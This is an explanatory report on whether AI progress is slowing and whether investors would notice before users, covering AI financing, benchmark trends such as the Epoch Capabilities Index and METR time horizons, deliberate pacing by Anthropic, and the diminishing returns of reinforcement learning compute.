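# Is AI progress slowing, and would investors notice before users do?

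## What would count as a slowdown, and as investors noticing first?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in what AI models can do and in what they cost to build and run. A model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of text, images and other data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The best-known models answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Since OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, investors have paid for an enormous expansion of the industry because they expect models to keep improving and customers to keep buying more.

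People have long argued about whether AI progress is slowing, and whether shareholders and lenders, whose money depends on the technology's future, would find out before the people and firms who use it every day. They often talk past each other because some use "slowdown" to refer to test scores and others to data-centre budgets.

### The chain from research to customers

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, divides the industry into five layers. The first is specialised chips. Companies such as Nvidia design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines made by ASML in the Netherlands. The second is data centres, the buildings full of servers in which the chips run, and the cloud services that rent them out. A handful of very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, build most AI data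 centres. They include Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. The third layer is data and the tools for preparing it, the fourth is the models, and the fifth is the applications that people use.

Research feeds into the chain mostly at the model layer. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic works out a method and then uses it to train a model, which can take months on many thousands of chips. The developer then runs the model to answer customers' requests, a process called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the amount of calculation needed to build or run a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date.

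Customers pay developers for inference, either through a subscription or by the token, a unit of text that is roughly three-quarters of a word. Developers pay cloud companies for compute, and cloud companies pay for chips.

A cloud company has to buy the chips and put up the building before any customer pays to use them, and investors' money covers that gap. Spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment is called capital spending. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) repeats a rule of thumb that the building accounts for about a quarter of a new data centre's cost and the equipment inside for the rest. The big technology companies used to pay for most of their investment with cash from their existing businesses. AI spending outgrew that cash, and they turned to bonds, leases, loans and private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly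 with a borrower and hold until they fall due. Some have also sold new shares. *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (Veiga, 2026) reported that Alphabet was raising $80 billion this way. Other borrowing hardly appears on the companies' own balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes such arrangements as "shadow borrowing" that ties data centres to private credit funds and insurers.

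Some of the money also returns to the company that supplied it. A chipmaker invests in or lends to a young cloud company, which then buys the chipmaker's chips. The German broadcaster DW found examples across the whole range of AI deals, and the IMF warned in April 2026 that some firms increasingly relied on them. These deals make a slowdown harder to detect, because a chipmaker's sales can rise even if no end customer has asked for more AI.

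"Investors" covers people in different positions, who do not always agree. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders charged AI firms 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, against 6.1 for other borrowers, as if AI were an ordinary risk. Share prices at the time implied extraordinary profits. Either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the returns. Share prices can also be hard to interpret, because the largest companies work in most of the five layers at once. A fall in Alphabet's shares could reflect worries about models, cloud services or advertising, so it tells us less than a fall in a specialised chipmaker's shares.

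### Five slowdowns

A slowdown in capability means that the best models improve by less each year than they did before. A slowdown in scaling returns means that each multiplication of compute produces a smaller improvement when training methods stay the same. A slowdown in efficiency means that researchers are finding fewer improvements to those methods that achieve the same performance with less compute.

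A little arithmetic shows how the three fit together. Suppose a model's score on some test depends on compute *C* and on the efficiency of the developer's methods *E* like this:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C × E)

Here *a* is a starting value and *b* is the scaling return, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute buys. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year and efficiency by a factor *h*, the yearly gain in capability is:

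yearly gain = b × (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ h)

In an invented example where *b* is 10 points, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold, the score rises by about 10.8 points a year. If compute growth drops to twofold, the gain falls to about 7.8 points. Capability growth has slowed, although scaling returns and efficiency growth are unchanged. If instead *b* falls to 8 and the developer raises compute eightfold, the yearly gain is about 11 points, slightly more than at the start, even though each tenfold increase in compute adds a fifth fewer points. Real scores do not follow so neat a formula, and the terms are not independent, because researchers need compute to discover efficient methods. Still, the example shows that nobody can infer the state of scaling returns from capability alone.

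A slowdown in capital spending affects AI progress by slowing the growth of compute, but the link is loose. Data centres take time to build, and better chips provide more compute per dollar, so compute can keep growing for a while after budgets stop growing.

The last kind of slowdown is among customers, and it can be measured in several ways. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use or pay for AI. Intensity is how much each adopter uses or spends. For example, if 1,000 firms each use two million tokens a month at $5 per million, they pay $10,000 in total. If 1,200 firms each use four million tokens a month a year later, but the price has dropped to $2 per million, they pay $9,600. The industry's revenue has fallen even though adoption has risen by a fifth and each firm's use has doubled. Someone who concluded from the revenue that "demand is falling" would be right about spending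 but would miss that total use had more than doubled.

These slowdowns can happen separately, and one can help a company that another would hurt. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argued that Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres to meet demand if models keep improving exponentially. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and use what they have. Their revenue could then keep rising while capital spending fell, much as Amazon's cash flow surged after it cut back warehouse construction following the pandemic. Chipmakers would not benefit in this way. Another analyst, Dan Ives, doubted that spending would drop at all, because if the leading developers slowed down, their rivals could use the time to catch up. Luria's argument also depends on customers continuing to pay for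 models that are no longer getting much better, which is not guaranteed.

### Slowing down on purpose

A developer can also slow down by choice rather than because of a technical limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to limit how fast they improve their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that safety work needed time to keep up. He did not propose halting training and expected progress to "still seem fast".

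Two months later Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. It also postponed a training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effects. Keeping the waiting period throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland suspects that the model slightly understates the delay. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, restraint on this scale would be almost impossible to see in yearly capability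 figures.

Restraint and technical limits could produce the same flat stretch on a chart, so identifying the cause requires other evidence. Under a technical limit, developers use more compute and get less from it, and this should happen to several of them at around the same time, including those that have not promised restraint. Under restraint, the return on compute stays the same, but the developer chooses not to use it. Developers usually announce restraint, and investors can trade on that news the same day, but nobody announces a technical limit. An announcement is still weak evidence of an actual slowdown, and Luria was unimpressed by the September calls because no developer had declared a moratorium on training.

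### Level, growth and change in growth

Suppose a quantity grows from 1 to 10 in one year and from 10 to 30 in the next. It is at its highest level yet, and it sped up in absolute terms, adding 20 units in the second year after adding 9 in the first. But its growth rate slowed severely, from 900% to 200%, though it is still growing faster than almost anything else in the economy. These descriptions are all true, and much of the disagreement over AI progress comes from people choosing different ones.

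For investors, especially those who own shares in equipment makers, the change in growth can matter more than the level. Suppose a cloud company needs one rack of chips for each unit of customer use, and use goes from 100 to 200 to 260 over two years. The company buys 100 racks in the first year and 60 in the second, ignoring replacements for worn-out chips and advance purchases. In that second year, customer use grows by 30% while the chipmaker's sales fall by 40%. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) quoted Erik Kratz, an investment manager, who gave this kind of exposure as the reason markets were punishing chip suppliers harder than hyperscalers.

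A fall in chip shares does not imply that anyone expects AI use to shrink. In July 2026, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) described investors who were preparing for capital spending to grow more slowly. They could be right even if spending reached a record.

### Three dates

Any claim that investors noticed first needs three dates: when the change happened, when somebody published data on it, and when prices or funding moved. The first two are easy to confuse. A survey published in June may describe what firms did in April, and a company's results describe a quarter that has already ended.

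Suppose customers cut back on AI in April and the figures appear in June.

| When AI shares fall | What the order means |
|---|---|
| February | Investors moved before users changed their behaviour |
| May | Users changed first; investors moved before the data appeared |
| June, after publication, or later | Users changed first and investors followed the data |

A newspaper could report both the February fall and the May fall as the market moving "before the data", but only the February fall would mean that investors had anticipated the April cutback by users. By May those users already knew they had cut back, and investors would only have found out quickly, perhaps from suppliers or from payment records that the public does not see.

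To establish the February case, a researcher needs records of use by date, such as tokens, paid accounts or invoices, that show growth continuing at its old rate on the day the shares fell and weakening afterwards. For the May case, the same records, once released, would show that growth weakened before the shares fell. If shares hold steady until the figures appear and then drop, investors were following. If shares fall and use never weakens, there was no slowdown to notice. The researcher needs to limit how long after a fall use has to weaken, because AI shares fall often enough that some fall will come before any slowdown.

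If investors react before users do, that does not prove they foresaw a slowdown. Share prices also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. On the September day when chip shares fell after the calls for restraint, Roytburg also noted rising oil prices, high bond yields and an expected increase in interest rates. Comparing AI shares with the rest of the market, and chipmakers with hyperscalers, helps to separate these causes. Investors can also cause the slowdown they appear to predict. If lenders stop funding a developer, it may have to raise prices or ration its service, and customers will then use less. A researcher would have to check whether the higher prices and tighter limits came before customers cut back, which would mean that investors caused the change.

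The evidence must also match the kind of slowdown in question. Chuck Carlson, a fund manager, told Reuters that he wanted to see cancelled orders and data-centre contracts, "versus just talk", before believing in a slowdown. That is a sensible test for capital spending, but it would not show whether customers were using fewer tokens or models had stopped improving, and a company might cancel a data centre because it could not borrow the money. Share prices can also fall before any such cancellations appear. During a sell-off that November, Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) quoted Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies, who said investors feared that the spending boom had peaked, although there was no compelling evidence of it "on the ground". Nobody could tell at the time from prices alone whether the sellers had noticed a slowdown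 early or were mistaken.

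## Are AI models improving more slowly?

Test results can settle whether AI progress is slowing, at least for skills that people know how to test, but share prices cannot. At the end of 2026, the tests show no slowdown. Since late 2024, the best models have improved more than twice as fast as before. It is less certain how fast models are improving at work that the tests cover badly, and how soon anyone would notice a slowdown.

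### Two scales and two kinds of straight line

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark is little use for following progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this by merging many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each test a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and assumes that

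expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be placed on the same scale without taking the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and these two values determine the rest of the scale.

In this formula, each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given problem by a fixed factor. A straight line on the ECI therefore means those odds multiply by the same factor every year. Because the scale has no true zero, the yearly gain can't be stated as a percentage increase in capability.

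METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human working time to find the time horizon.

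A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

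METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up is a doubling, so a straight line means exponential growth in task length. If horizons rose from one hour to two, four and eight at equal intervals, the line would be straight. If they rose from one hour to two, three and four, the line would flatten, even though they gained an hour each time.

Equal steps on that chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour.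 If Fithian is right, METR's chart overstates progress in those years relative to later progress.

Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no scale of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so scores can rank models but cannot show whether progress is speeding up or "hitting the wall". This is a fair warning about any single chart, but it is weaker if scales built in different ways show a speedup or slowdown at the same time.

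### The April 2026 test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for such a change in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which requires a model to write working machine-learning code within five attempts and without outside tools.

To each measure they fitted eight curves:

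- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, for reasoning models and for all others
- a line with at most one bend, placed wherever the data favoured it
- five curves that can only get steeper: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a finite date

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed.

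A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months and measured the error. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time, until it reached the latest data. It also tried four ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main releases of three developers, and checked whether dropping an observation changed which curve predicted best.

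Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three, the pair of straight lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, showing no acceleration. That may be because developers had not trained their models for such constrained conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

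The test was better suited to finding an acceleration than a slowdown, because five of the eight curves could not bend downwards. Several of those five also predicted well on individual measures, so the data could not show whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating. Epoch could not isolate the cause either, because developers had started to use more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. If reinforcement learning was responsible, the boost might run out. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

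### The index up to November 2026

No such return had appeared in the ECI by late 2026. Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI estimated that record-setting reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models that began with GPT-4. The pace was also steady. The record rose by 13.4 points (14.8 a year) from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 12.5 points (14.9 a year) from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

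The summer of 2026 could have looked like a slowdown, but stronger models followed. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in Epoch's September data had beaten it. The trend line had reached about 165 by the end of August, which left the frontier about 2.5 points below the trend. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for the top score at 169. On 11 November, the same newsletter reported a score of 174 for the new Claude Fable 5.2.

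Epoch's trend line, extended to 12 November, gives a score of 168.0. That suggests Fable 5.2 is 6 points, or about five months of progress, ahead of the trend. But the comparison mixes two versions of the index, and Epoch re-estimates every score as it adds tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports lower scores for models that Epoch later revised upward.

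| Model | 1 September data | Lee's reading | October–November readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161 | 162 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 164 | 166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 166 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 174 |

In the latest readings, Fable 5.2 scores 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. Adding that to Astra's earlier score of 166 gives 171, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score had already risen by about a point between the September data and Lee's reading, so Fable 5.2 belongs at 170 or 171 on the trend line's scale. That is 2 to 3 points above the trend, or about two months of progress, and well inside the range of 164.5 to 174.1 where Epoch would expect nine out of ten new record-holders to fall on that date. The newest models are on or slightly ahead of the fast trend, but a single high score doesn't prove that progress has accelerated further.

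### A ruler that is too short

METR's figures also show fast growth, though they depend more on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times before and after this change.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
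|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. The new series reuses the old estimates for the oldest models, but the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper although the models themselves had not changed. Growth has been faster since 2024 on both sets of tasks, so the change of tasks cannot be the whole explanation. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* recorded a further update in February, which put the doubling time since 2023 at about 123 days. It listed horizons of about six and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March.

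After that, METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure the models. To locate a horizon, it needs tasks that a model usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic.

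A chart cannot show a slowdown if models with 20-hour and 60-hour horizons might look much the same on it. METR published a longer and more open-ended set of tests on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

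METR is also trying a method that does not need ever longer tasks. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months apart. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot was small and covered only one task, with a result that can be checked by timing the program. But repeating it with each new model would show whether the gains were shrinking.

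### The acceleration inside Anthropic

Public scores cover only released models. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data on its research, including results for unreleased models. The company kept the right to redact what METR published and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

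METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR also thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing part of the research.

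Epoch's public scores provide a rough check. Anthropic's best released model gained 13.5 points a year between October 2024 and September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gained 22 points a year, about 1.7 times as fast. Some of this speedup was catching up, which a company can do without moving the frontier any faster. Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and had taken the lead by June, while the highest score from any company rose at nearly the same rate in both periods.

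Fable 5 also belongs to a new class of Anthropic models, called Mythos, so the acceleration could be a single jump. If we exclude Fable 5 and end with Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic's pace is 18 points a year, only about a third faster than before. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue for a single jump from the released models alone, but thinks the internal models rule it out. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. On that reading, Anthropic's progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's headline figure.

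How long the faster pace can last depends partly on AI's own contribution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who did not work on the assessment, estimated how much help researchers must be getting. Compute also drives capability, so if better methods alone account for the doubling, they must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally:

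rate of better methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same compute, making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. All of this rests on a very simple model, which implies that AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. If that help levelled off, progress would slow again even without a technical barrier.

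### What the scores leave out

Nearly all the evidence of acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. That makes them ideal for reinforcement learning, and developers have concentrated on them. Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. Progress is uneven even within these subjects. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1.

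Models do less well on tests of judgement. For its November update, METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get. They did best on well-defined coding and data analysis and struggled to design informative experiments or interpret the results. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found the same in November for the two models that by then topped the ECI.

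Most of these results don't measure how fast models are improving. A model can be worse than people at designing experiments and still be improving quickly. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in the summer, has models play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether they learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence of this in July. That gap matters to anybody who hopes to use AI as an employee, but this is a first measurement, and Epoch would have to test several generations of models to show a slowdown.

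In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of the research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. These gaps are a good reason to distrust conversions of index scores into months of human work. They are weaker evidence of a slowdown, because four months at one company is a short record, and growth below a forecast can still be as fast as past growth. METR has found exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels.

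Saturation, by contrast, makes progress look slower than it is. Under the ECI's formula, a gain in ability that raises a model's score from 50% to 67% on one test raises it only from 98% to 99% on an easier but equally steep test. In Epoch's trials with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%, which leaves later models almost no room to improve, so results at that difficulty alone would soon suggest a plateau. But at the hardest difficulty it won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

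Epoch keeps adding harder tests to the ECI for this reason. In MirrorCode, one of its newer benchmarks, models rebuild whole programs from scratch, and the best model had scored 56% by July. But adding tests keeps shifting the scale, as the revisions to GPT-6 Astra's score show. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon corrects for the rising cost of running frontier models, so the same gain in ability could become more expensive without these charts showing it.

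### How long a slowdown could stay hidden

The 13 record-setting models in Epoch's September data typically lie 1.2 points above or below the trend line, and a new record came about every seven and a half weeks. If the pace now halved, to 7 points a year, each new record would fall about one point further below the old trend line than the one before. The first would be indistinguishable from the usual scatter, and the second probably would be too. After four new records, a standard test for a change in slope would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown.

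| New pace | New records needed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year (half) | 4 | 7 months |
| 10.5 points a year (a quarter slower) | 8 | 14 months |
| 0 (a complete stop) | none | 3 months |

These figures assume that records keep arriving as often, that the scatter stays the same and that the researcher knows when the slowdown began. In a real slowdown, records would probably become rarer, which would lengthen the wait. If progress halved in early December 2026, the ECI would probably not show it before July 2027.

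A complete stop would show sooner, because the trend line would keep rising while the record stayed the same. The summer record of 162.5 would have fallen below Epoch AI's 90% range in mid-September if no model had beaten it. It has also become unusual for one model to lead the index for long. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found in July that no other model had led for much more than three months.

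The index can't detect small changes. Even if Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run had halted all progress for that time, it would have set the index back by about 1.6 points, barely more than the usual distance between a new record and the trend line.

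## Does extra computing still buy as much improvement?

Capability has kept rising at the fast pace that began in late 2024, but developers have also kept using far more compute. If each doubling of compute now brings less improvement than it used to, keeping up that pace is getting more expensive. Nobody outside the leading developers can directly measure how much improvement each doubling brings. Public evidence suggests that reinforcement learning, one way of using compute, has become much more expensive to expand, and that progress has so far continued anyway.

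### The scaling law

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average across tokens. A loss of 2.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%.

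Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, along a curve known as a scaling law:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Here *C* is compute and *L₀* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because many sentences can continue in more than one way. Developers estimate the constants *A* and *α* from smaller training runs. The law applies when the training method stays the same and the amount of text and model size grow with compute.

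In an invented example, *L₀* is 1.7, *A* is 1 and *α* is 0.15, with compute counted in multiples of the first model's.

| Compute | Loss above the irreducible level | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 1.83 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part of the loss. Going from 1 unit to 100 takes 99 extra units and lowers the loss by 0.50, to 2.20. Going from 100 to 10,000 takes 9,900 extra units and lowers it by 0.25, to 1.95. The average improvement per extra unit is 200 times smaller in the second step, but the scaling law predicts exactly this decline, so it isn't a sign that scaling returns have slowed. They would have slowed if the model with 10,000 units had a loss of 2.05 instead of 1.95, because the second hundredfold increase would then have removed only 30% of the remaining removable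 loss instead of half.

The formula also doesn't measure how useful a given fall in loss is. Even a small drop, such as from 1.95 to 1.83, could be the difference between a model failing a task and completing it.

To check whether frontier models still lie on the curve, a researcher would need the loss and compute of several models that a developer trained the same way. Developers publish little of this data and change their methods from one model to the next.

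### Three places to use compute

Compute can go into pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, where the finished model can reason for longer or make several attempts. A developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning once, however many customers the model serves, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question.

People who say "scaling" has stalled usually mean pretraining, as in the late-2024 reports that it had hit a wall. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time and gave developers two more ways to use computing power: reinforcement learning after pretraining, and longer reasoning when a model answers a question.

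### Why the boost from reinforcement learning should fade

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares their slopes. Multiplying the inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore quadrupled the odds of a correct answer, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute doubled them. A developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to get from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's curve for its next model, o3, fits this well, rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute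 increased 10,000-fold.

Ord concludes that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model's results about as much as letting it use three times as many tokens. In OpenAI's own comparisons, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matched o3 with a similar reduction. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 received ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

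Although reinforcement learning turned extra compute into improvement inefficiently, scaling it up was still well worthwhile at first because it started with very little compute. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and the developer keeps multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning by ten.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
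| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same improvement. Going from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pretraining adds only 9% to the total training compute, but going from an equal amount to ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

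By then, Ord estimated, developers had expanded reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold expansion would multiply the total by about a million (strictly, half a million). Ord roughly guesses that an expansion of this size would be needed to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take about 100 times as much pretraining. For Grok 4, which used 200,000 chips in one data centre, it would require a million data centres of that size. Ord expected "another jump or two" in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and then the end of cheap gains from reinforcement learning.

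Reinforcement learning would still improve models after that, but more slowly. Once it takes up a fixed share of training, it can grow no faster than training as a whole. If Ord's estimates are right, OpenAI expanded its reinforcement learning about a hundredfold in the eleven months between announcing o1 and releasing GPT-5, which helped roughly as much as a tenfold increase in tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If reinforcement learning grew at that rate, each year's growth would help only as much as increasing tokens about 2.2 times. That is just over one doubling a year, compared with more than three in the eleven months before GPT-5.

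More of the progress would then have to come from longer reasoning, which already accounted for most of it in the early reasoning models. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, which Anthropic had probably used to make it. When both models used the same number of tokens, the new one was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which also made each answer about 30 times as expensive to produce.

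### The replies, and what happened in 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve results on problems a model can already sometimes solve. But reinforcement learning also lets a model solve problems that the earlier model could not have solved with any amount of reasoning. Since o3, developers have put much of their effort into extending reinforcement learning to new subjects, so a slope measured on competition mathematics misses part of the improvement from that compute.

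Epoch AI also thinks there is too little evidence for the 10,000-fold figure, since Ord read the slopes off a handful of points. It adds that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, though Ord's paper reproduces a later version of the chart that includes them.

A more serious objection is that better methods can make the slope steeper. In one reinforcement learning experiment, an improved method's slope was more than twice that of an older one, although the experiment used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a tiny share of training costs, and Epoch AI thinks developers have probably become much more efficient since then.

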